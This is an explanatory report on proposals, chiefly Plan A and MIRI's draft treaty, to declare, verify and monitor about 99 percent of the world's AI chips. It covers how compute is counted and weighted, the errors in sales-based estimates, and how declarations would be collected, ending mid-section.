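# Declaring and Retrofitting Nearly All of the World's AI Compute: How It Could Be Done and Why the Last Percent Is Hard

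## The proposal to account for nearly all AI compute

AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and several proposals for an international agreement on AI begin with a count of those chips. Owners and governments would declare where the chips are, outside inspectors would check the declarations, and engineers would fit data centres with equipment that lets a rival state see what kind of work goes on inside. The target is to cover around 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. No government or international body has yet counted chips on that scale.

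### The hardware and the unit

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They have little in common with the parts in household electronics. A single Nvidia H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so a laptop that costs less than that almost certainly doesn't contain one. Companies house AI chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and sometimes their own power supply.

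The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training makes or changes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. Much of the hardware can do either, so an inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. "Compute" means both the capacity of chips to calculate and the amount of calculation they do.

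Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them would mislead. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which allows Google and Nvidia chips to be compared on one scale. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of data-centre growth, defines it as the number of H100s that would deliver the same 8-bit throughput (the rate of low-precision arithmetic). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had 0.5 million H100-equivalents and 0.6 gigawatts of power in spring 2026, with an estimated four of its eight buildings running.

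It makes sense to count compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to track. A finished model is a file, and a research idea can be passed on in conversation, but chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) ranks computing power among the most promising points for verifying what AI developers do, and the first reason it gives is that advanced AI requires it. States could control the movement of the hardware, change its design, or both. Data centres and their power sources are also visible from outside, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out in the context of arms control.

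However, a data centre can be visible without being on a list. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public map of large data centres, built from satellite images, permits and company announcements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that by November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A treaty body could account for more, because it would have owners' records and rights of entry, which Epoch lacks. Epoch's coverage still gives an idea of how much the body would rely on declarations.

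### Plan A

The 99 percent goal is defined mostly by one proposal, *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The document, by six authors, is a year-by-year scenario with supplements on the details. *AI 2040* presents its policies, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, arrives in 2040. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project has it arriving in 2030.

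Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if each side cheats as hard as it can. It therefore has to account for nearly all AI chips. If China could hide a tenth of its chips, American officials would struggle to tell whether it was keeping the deal or racing in secret, and Chinese officials would have the same trouble with the United States.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips. Alexander considers this easy, since only a few companies design AI chips and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. The governments would also locate all existing chips. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators would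 trace the rest through the chipmakers' customer records. Owners would then move almost all the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could enter.

For the companies involved, the rules would come to this:

- Chip factories register with their government and accept inspections.
- Buyers, such as Google, do the same, and need permission to resell.
- Data centres register too, and pass inspections only if they are very secure against cyber-attack.
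- Data centres that train models publish basic facts about their operations, such as the size of training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
- Eventually, either government can halt the chips remotely.

Some critics have called this a global panopticon. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates medicines like Xanax in much the same way, factory by factory and pharmacy by pharmacy, and that most people never notice. That seems right about the burden on ordinary life. The comparison is less helpful on whether nearly all compute could be accounted for, because drug regulators tolerate a good deal of leakage and Plan A could not.

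Inside the whitesites, companies would keep training models and serving customers. The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable the models may be and raise it together over time. Research would be public, but customers' conversations would stay private. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the chips are there and also tell permitted work from forbidden work on machines that run day and night.

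The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another research group, published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which states would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can develop it safely, and would gather all but small groups of chips into declared sites. MIRI accepts that the world would forgo useful AI capabilities and that verification could leak sensitive information. Like Plan A, the draft depends on knowing where nearly every chip is. But Plan A lets frontier AI development continue, so it needs much finer monitoring than a halt, which leaves inspectors with less activity to judge.

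### How much the plan's authors expect to find

The most quoted figure is 98.5 percent, which Alexander gives as the AI Futures Project's estimate of the share of existing chips that the two governments could track down. The notes to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, put about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that their owners could declare. This second figure describes where the chips are, so it could be true even if nobody had declared any.

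Discussions of the plan also mention a far smaller remainder, 0.1 percent. This is the optimistic end of an 80 percent interval for the share of compute that stays unmonitored, not the AI Futures Project's expected value. One branch of the scenario assumes that a single cheater, the hidden project, holds about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has roughly 200 million, or 0.25 percent of the total. These figures don't contradict each other, but substituting one for another can introduce an error of a factor of ten or more.

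It is also unclear whose chips the 98.5 percent covers. Alexander begins with existing chips in general and ends with the United States confident that at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips are in whitesites. If the first figure is a share of the world's chips, the second doesn't follow from it. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If those two countries held all the world's compute, China's share would be about 6 percent. If the missing 1.5 percent of the world total were all in China, it would be a quarter of China's compute. Each party to such a deal would therefore want a coverage figure for the other party, not just a world average.

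Alexander also assumes that every chip governments track down will end up in an audited site, whereas real programmes lose some items at every handover.

### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage is the share of the world's AI compute that has passed a given step, and there are four distinct steps. Compute is *declared* when an owner or state has formally stated which chips it holds and where. It is *checked* when an independent party has confirmed that statement, for example by comparing it with production records or by visiting. It is *fitted* when monitoring equipment has been installed on the chips or in the building. It is *monitored* when that equipment works and the verifier, the outside party that checks the data centre, gets reliable results.

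Each step can only draw on compute that got through the step before, so the shares multiply:

overall coverage = declared × checked × fitted × monitored

If each of the four steps is 99.5 percent complete, which would be an excellent result for any of them, overall coverage is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995, or 98.0 percent. The table applies this to an illustrative world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents, far below the 200 million that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029.

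| Step | Share that passes | H100-equivalents left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 99.5% | 29.85 million | 150,000 |
| Checked | 99.5% | 29.70 million | 149,000 |
| Fitted | 99.5% | 29.55 million | 149,000 |
| Monitored | 99.5% | 29.40 million | 148,000 |

The total loss is about 600,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than the Abilene site held in spring 2026. If each of the four steps reached 99 percent, the programme would finish at about 96 percent. To finish at 99 percent, each step would have to reach about 99.75 percent (the fourth root of 0.99), which allows a loss of roughly 75,000 H100-equivalents per step in the illustrative stock.

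When the gaps are small, adding them up gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the percentages, and it shows why a weak early step matters so much. If governments have located and declared 98.5 percent of the chips, and the three later steps each reach 99.5 percent, then working monitoring covers about 97.0 percent. Better equipment in the known data centres can't make up for the undeclared chips, because governments can only include those by searching for and finding them.

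Multiplying the shares gives an exact result only if each one is a share of what survived the previous step. If officials measured every step against the whole world stock instead, four gaps of 0.5 percent could mean a total loss of anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percent, depending on how many of the same chips failed at each step. The first two rows of the table add up to about 300,000 H100-equivalents of unaccounted compute, meaning compute that exists but is missing from the checked declarations. The other 300,000 or so is in known buildings, but its equipment is either not yet installed or not working, and inspectors can go back to it.

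Monitoring may turn out to be the weakest of the four steps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), whose authors also co-wrote Plan A, proposes that AI companies log all the work their chips do and let auditors test the logs. It argues that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. That figure doesn't carry over directly to Plan A, because the scheme concerns how companies divide compute between research and customers and doesn't use Plan A's treaty hardware. Still, a 6 percent failure at the last step would cap overall coverage at 94 percent, even if governments had declared, checked and fitted every chip.

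How much missing compute is tolerable is partly a political question. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Each government chose its number by weighing how much doubt it could accept against how much spying it would have to allow, not by calculating it from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection.

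### The position in December 2026

No worldwide regime for declaring AI chips exists, though leaders have started to discuss AI in terms that could lead towards one. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI safeguards were necessary. Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details, and according to the Chinese account, AI was to remain under human control. Neither leader committed to counting chips.

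At home, the Trump administration has relied on promises from companies. In late September, Trump and the heads of AI firms signed an agreement that Trump called morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board, which is due to meet by January 31, 2027. These promises concern what the models can do and don't address where the hardware is. The closest thing to a chip declaration is probably a set of American rules from January 2026, which Astral Codex Ten describes as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and show that those customers verify their own customers.

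American diplomacy on AI hardware has mostly aimed to secure supply. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration under Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, and the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure (UA.News, *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*). Some observers see Pax Silica as a way to blunt China's power over the supply chain, which would make it an awkward base for a count that China has to join. China's top diplomat said in June that Beijing was speeding up work on its own project, a global AI cooperation organisation (Semafor, *A new plan emerges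 for AI apocalypse avoidance*).

The team behind Plan A has meanwhile been promoting smaller steps. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, asks AI companies to report regularly how they use their compute and to let third-party auditors verify the reports. This reporting and auditing could begin without a treaty.

The monitoring technology is not ready either, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey from December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to restart. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

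## Deciding what counts as AI compute and estimating the world total

To claim that 99 percent of the world's AI compute is under monitoring, a treaty body needs an estimate of the total. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which derives them mainly from chipmakers' accounts. These estimates depend on decisions about what to include, and several of those decisions shift the total by at least as much as Plan A's margin of about one percentage point.

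### Which chips belong in the total

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public database, covers dedicated AI accelerators, meaning chips that companies sell for AI work in data centres. The makers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese firms, Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming cards, though some people use the gaming cards for AI. It also rounds sales of the L40, a weaker Nvidia data-centre chip, down to zero. Its ownership figures omit the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design, and Epoch AI notes that the two companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

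These omissions hardly matter for Epoch's purpose of tracking AI progress. A treaty would need a stricter definition, because a government that wanted spare compute would look first at whatever the definition left out. Gaming cards are hard to classify because counting them would extend the total to homes and offices all over the world, while excluding them would leave some usable capacity outside the agreement. One workable rule might be to count a gaming card only once it is installed in a data centre.

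A treaty that excluded the A100, the generation before the H100, as obsolete would use up nearly its whole margin for undeclared compute on that one product line. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023. Each has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, so together they come to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9 percent of the illustrative world stock of 30 million.

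Epoch doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. It estimates that a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, and that scrapped hardware makes little difference to the total because sales have grown so fast. That's reasonable for a trend line but a problem for a treaty, because a total built from sales is the same whether an owner scrapped 50,000 chips or hid them.

The world total also depends on whether it includes chips that haven't been installed. Epoch AI counts chips as soon as they are delivered and ready to install. By its figures, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. If owners had declared every operating chip that day, they would have covered 80 percent of the total sold. The other fifth wasn't necessarily hidden, because new chips take time to put into service. But uninstalled chips are easier to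 divert than installed ones, so the safer definition covers every chip from the time it leaves the factory until someone proves it has been destroyed.

A legal threshold can also change the total. An American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster's worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. If a treaty had a similar cut-off, raising it could increase the reported coverage even if no more chips were found.

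### How to weigh one chip against another

The H100-equivalent weights each chip by its specified peak 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the H20, which Nvidia made much slower for sale in China, counts as about 0.15. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia sold nearly a million H20s in 2024, equal to only 144,000 H100-equivalents. This is partly why China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of the compute, shares that *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from Epoch's work.

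Peak speed is a theoretical figure, though, and chips also differ in how much memory they have, how quickly they can reach it and how mature their software is. Epoch considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When a finished model runs on long tasks, the chip instead spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

In November 2026 Epoch introduced a second measure for that kind of work, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when AI agents are working with very long documents or histories, about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) each. The score depends on memory, connections between chips and low-precision arithmetic. On this index one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is worth eight of the older H200s, a far bigger advantage than its peak speed suggests. *AI inference capacity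 grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch's Jason Li, found that the world's capacity for such work grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit compute.

How much a chip counts toward the world total depends on the measure used. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of the world's peak compute and about 73 percent of its inference capacity, according to a Russian report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The table applies those shares to the illustrative total of 30 million H100-equivalents, with 600,000 of them assumed to be missing from the declarations.

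| Missing hardware | Coverage by peak speed | Coverage by inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| 600,000 H100-equivalents of other chips | 98.0% | 98.9% |

The two cases are the same when measured by peak speed, but when measured by inference capacity, one is very close to 99 percent and the other has nearly three times as much missing. Neither measure is precise. When Epoch checked its index by running the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered only about half the calculated throughput.

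One could also weight chips by how well they are connected, giving full weight only to those in big, well-connected clusters, because a thousand chips in a thousand separate offices can't easily train a large model together. In ChinaTalk's model, Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, but that share rises to about a third when counting only compute they could use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips sit in much larger clusters.

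The best weighting depends on what a government fears. Peak speed in large clusters is probably the better measure if the concern is a secret training run, and inference capacity if it is a large workforce of AI agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's group, similarly counts the world stock by processing performance, then uses memory bandwidth to work out how many research agents the chips could run. A treaty could require 99 percent on both measures. In any case, the parties should settle the choice before the declarations are in, because afterward each will know which measure favors it.

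### Working out the stock from sales

Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, but as listed companies they do publish revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI gets from one to the other like this:

1. Take Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue, which was $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.
2. Keep the part that Nvidia reports as "compute", $102.3 billion, and drop the networking equipment.
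3. Remove software and cloud services. Epoch assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue, which leaves about $97 to $101 billion.
4. Divide the money among chip models, using what Nvidia told investors about how each generation was selling.
5. Divide each model's revenue by its average price. For an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, Epoch uses $25,000 to $32,000, based on press reports and analysts' estimates.
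6. Multiply the number of chips of each model by its speed relative to an H100, and add everything up.

The fifth step is the least certain, because large buyers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. It could be checked in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for about $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch's estimate of Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. That would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at the $25,000 implied by Huang's figures. The difference in price alone accounts for the gap of 800,000 chips, which is 2.7 percent of the illustrative world stock.

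Huang also disclosed three million Blackwell chips, whereas Epoch's model estimated 2.54 million, about 15 percent too few. Epoch suggests it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, set prices a little too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper versions. It left the discrepancy unresolved because the estimate was close enough for its purposes. But the gap is 460,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100, so it exceeds the 300,000 H100-equivalents that make up 1 percent of the illustrative stock.

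Epoch uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip designer that handles their production, so Epoch estimates how much Google pays Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per TPU, which is the modelled production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies on a company disclosure about one chip, the Trainium2, and on evidence from large Amazon data centres and analysts. It takes its Huawei figures directly from outside analysts. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

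Factory capacity provides a check on estimates based on revenue. An advanced AI chip needs a piece of silicon cut from an advanced wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a package that joins them. TSMC does most of this packaging with a process called CoWoS. An outsider who knows how many packaging wafers TSMC can process, and how many chips fit on each, can calculate a ceiling on output. If the revenue estimate is above that ceiling, at least one of the two figures is wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of wafers, packaging and memory for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this work as an extension of the sales data, so agreement between the two probably isn't fully independent confirmation. The component estimates also can't reveal errors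 about Huawei, which they don't cover.

### The published estimates

Epoch's figure for the total has risen quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the stock at 17.1 million in early 2026. The AI Index apparently used Epoch's data, since the growth rate and Nvidia's share both match. The estimate of 20 million sold by the end of 2025 is higher still. Different cut-off dates must explain some of the spread, and revisions probably explain some too.

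A more current figure has to be extrapolated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart of sales in the last quarter of 2025, adds up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If sales then grew at the rate Epoch reports, the stock would have reached about 33 million by the middle of 2026 and more than 40 million by the end of September. The illustrative 30 million is therefore roughly right for mid-2026 but low for December.

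Press reports often mix up chips and H100-equivalents. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cited Epoch AI for about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. That seems to be a count of physical chips, whereas the similar figure for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips each count for much more than one H100. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch's *AI chips* page lists as 2 million H100-equivalents. A treaty negotiator who treated the two figures as the same could be wrong by half the world stock.

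Epoch AI attaches 90 percent confidence intervals to its sales figures where it can. In most of them, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The Nvidia ranges are tighter. The estimate for H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2024 is 681,000, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in early 2024, the range is 6,250 to 25,000, and a note beside it describes Huawei's intervals as "relatively unprincipled". One line of early Amazon chips has no range and is labelled "more speculative". The world total should be more certain than the individual figures, because some of their errors cancel out. A wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices wouldn't cancel out, because it would push many entries in the same direction.

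A register of AI compute is hard to keep complete because the stock grows so fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The accumulated stock grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, a complete register that got no new entries would be 1 percent short in about four days. Sales data also lag behind the hardware. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

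Ownership is more encouraging, because five companies could declare most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest "hyperscalers" (operators of huge data-centre networks), owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The other 29 percent, which would be about 8.7 million H100-equivalents in the illustrative stock, is spread among all other owners. These figures cover who owns the chips, not who uses them, and Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train on.

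Epoch estimates national shares from customs records, which work fairly well because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78 percent. The ratio of American to Chinese compute since 2022 is about seven to one, well below the 16 to one that 80,000 Hours gave, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. If a missing 1.5 percent of the world total were all in China, it would be about 15 percent of China's compute on Epoch's figures, not a quarter.

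These shares also have errors. Epoch's Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion for the same trade. Rented compute adds more uncertainty. If China holds 10 percent of the world's compute at home and Chinese companies rent a fifth of the compute they use from abroad, they use about 12.5 percent of the world's total. ChinaTalk put the rented part at more than a third in April 2026 and, using a new model, at about a fifth by November.

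### Counting sites instead

Another way to estimate the total is to list the data centres and add up their compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this with an Epoch dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which captured an estimated 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch's satellite-based map had similar coverage, at 15 percent in November 2025.

A list of sites can only provide a minimum. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's supercomputer data to compare countries, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds for this reason, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters. The 10 to 20 percent figure came from comparing the dataset's performance with estimates of chip production and sales. Anyone counting sites needs such estimates to calculate what share of the world total they have found, so errors in the estimates carry over to that share.

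Site counts are much better at showing where compute is. ChinaTalk used Epoch's site data to calculate that data centres in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, which a revenue model could not have shown. The method may also get easier as the largest sites grow. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the total stock has grown.

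### Certifying 99 percent

Suppose states declare 29.7 million H100-equivalents and outside experts estimate the world total at 30 million (both figures are illustrative). Coverage appears to be 99 percent, but if the estimate could be off by 5 percent either way, the true total could be anywhere from 28.5 to 31.5 million. At the low end, states would have declared more compute than exists. If the total were 31.5 million, coverage would be 94.3 percent and 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be undeclared, more than three times what the hidden project holds in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

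To certify that coverage is at least 99 percent, the verifier has to rule out any total larger than the declared amount divided by 0.99:

largest possible total ≤ declared compute ÷ 0.99

If states declare 29.7 million chips, that covers 99 percent of the world's chips only if the total is at most 30 million, so an estimate of 30 million can't be too low at all. Even if states declared all of the world's 30 million chips, the verifier would have to rule out a total above 30.3 million, which means knowing the total to within 1 percent on the upper side. Epoch's Blackwell estimate was off by about 15 percent, for the company it understands best. Inspecting the declared sites more thoroughly doesn't help here, because it reduces uncertainty about the declared amount, not the total.

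If Nvidia and the other chipmakers shared their sales records, a treaty body would know how many chips of each model they had shipped and who first bought them. It would no longer have to infer sales from revenue by guessing at prices and product mix. Officials could then subtract scrapped chips and compare the result with the declarations, a calculation called a material balance. Smuggled chips would still be in the world total, because the maker sold them to someone, but they would be listed under the wrong country. Emily Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

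However, the records would have to come from every maker, and those from Chinese makers may be the hardest to get or to trust. Huawei sold an estimated 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 percent of the total in Voronoi's chart. If the true figure were double that, as the upper end of Epoch AI's range for the 910C allowed in 2024, the world total for the quarter would be nearly 3 percent higher. Even perfect records from every other maker wouldn't be enough to certify 99 percent. Epoch also reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, so most of the remaining doubt would be about China, the country whose total American officials would most want to know.

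## Collecting declarations from owners and governments

Chipmakers' sales records show roughly how many AI chips exist and who first bought them. To learn where the chips are now and who holds them, a treaty body has to ask owners and governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, gives detailed rules for collecting this information. Plan A would need much the same paperwork.

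### Who files, and what an entry holds

A first declaration would probably follow the chip from the factory to the data centre, with a filing at each stage:

1. The chipmaker lists the chips it has shipped, with the serial number, model and first buyer of each.
2. The server builder, such as Dell or Supermicro, lists which chips went into which servers and who bought them.
3. The owner lists the chips it holds, site by site.
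4. The data centre lists the hardware in its halls, including machines that belong to tenants.
5. The state merges these filings, adds its own chips and signs the result.

The same chip should therefore appear in several reports. If a server builder reports selling a chip that no owner reports having, officials know which buyer to contact.

Under MIRI's draft, each state sends its register to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers "where available". It would also need to record each chip's owner and status (running, spare, under repair, in transit or waiting to be destroyed). Serial numbers matter more than the draft's wording suggests, because without them an inspector who sees a thousand chips in March can't tell whether a colleague saw the same chips somewhere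 else in January.

*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international chip register, calls for identifiers that are hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. Today's chips mostly don't meet that standard, but the register would start with their ordinary serial numbers. Buyers would have to confirm every sale, because otherwise a seller could keep chips and report them as sold. Each buyer would also have to name the people who really control it, so that a shell company couldn't conceal the owner.

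### Cut-off dates and updates

All the filings have to describe the same moment, or a chip in transit may be counted twice or not at all. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to submit their registers. If the world's stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it will grow 37 percent in that time, and a register that described the first day but was submitted on the last would cover only 73 percent of the chips in existence by then.

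After that, the draft requires an update at least every 90 days. At the same growth rate, a register that relied only on these updates would be 21 percent short by the time each one arrived. MIRI therefore proposes monitoring the chip factories too, so that new chips enter the records before delivery. Plan A would depend on factory monitoring even more, because that plan lets the build-out continue.

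Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, each side provided full data on its missiles and bombers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and updated it every six months. Between updates, it sent notices when individual missiles or bombers moved or changed status. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. This seems a good model for chips, although a chip register would have tens of millions of entries, while New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The system also depended on goodwill, and the exchanges broke down in 2023 after Russia suspended its participation.

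### Corrections and penalties

Inspectors can account for almost everything a government declares and still learn little about what it left out, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons accounted for almost all of the declared stockpile, but they also found traces and records that didn't fit the declaration. Syria amended it at least 17 times over the next decade, and many of the inspectors' questions were still open when the Assad government fell in December 2024. UN-backed investigators also blamed that government for a 2017 sarin attack.

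Chip owners would file far more corrections than Syria did, mostly for innocent reasons. A sensible treaty might let them correct mistakes without penalty for the first few months, then punish errors that inspectors find more heavily than errors that owners report. Honest mistakes should include both overcounts and undercounts, so it would be suspicious if a state's corrections only ever added chips, and only after someone else had found them.

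For companies, *OHGOOD* proposes a deposit and penalties ranging from warning letters to criminal charges. The chipmaker would pay, say, 5 percent of a chip's price when making it, and whoever owned it would get the money back in five yearly instalments as long as the registration was accurate. An unclaimed instalment would alert officials to a missing chip. The deposit on a $40,000 chip would be $2,000, so a hidden project with 500,000 such chips would forfeit $1 billion on hardware worth $20 billion. That might deter a company but probably not a government that thought superintelligence was at stake.

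Governments are harder to penalise. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry, after which the Executive Council can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either country could block penalties against itself. The other would then have to rely on the draft's provision for states to take protective measures themselves.

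### MIRI's consolidation rule

The draft's main rule requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, if fast links connect them (more than 25 gigabits per second between machines), or if they work together on a task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, are over the limit.

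Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The number also fits the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a training run needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, beyond which training is banned.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with monitoring added. Groups of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To encourage this, governments could buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. The declared facilities would have to be few enough to monitor, and inspectors might need to be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours. Moving the hardware could take longer than finding it, because the receiving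 sites may need new buildings.

States would locate the largest clusters first. The table shows the draft's timetable alongside the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the 10^24 limit.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned level | Located by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
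| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would find all but the very largest clusters at about the time each could finish a banned training run, or a little before. This is a good way to set priorities under a halt, but it works less well for Plan A, where a government might want hidden chips to run AI agents and wouldn't need to train anything from scratch.

The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline, which applies to every cluster above the limit. Perhaps MIRI expects owners to report within 120 days and authorities to need two years to find those who don't. In that case, the first register would be officially complete long before anyone could confirm that it included all the smaller clusters.

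The treaty body would have to rely most on owners' honesty for small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method of finding chips is at different cluster sizes. They consider mandatory reporting very useful down to 16 H100-equivalents. They rate satellites and aircraft as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100. Sales records also become less reliable at around 100 for a government searching its own territory.

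### The coverage curve

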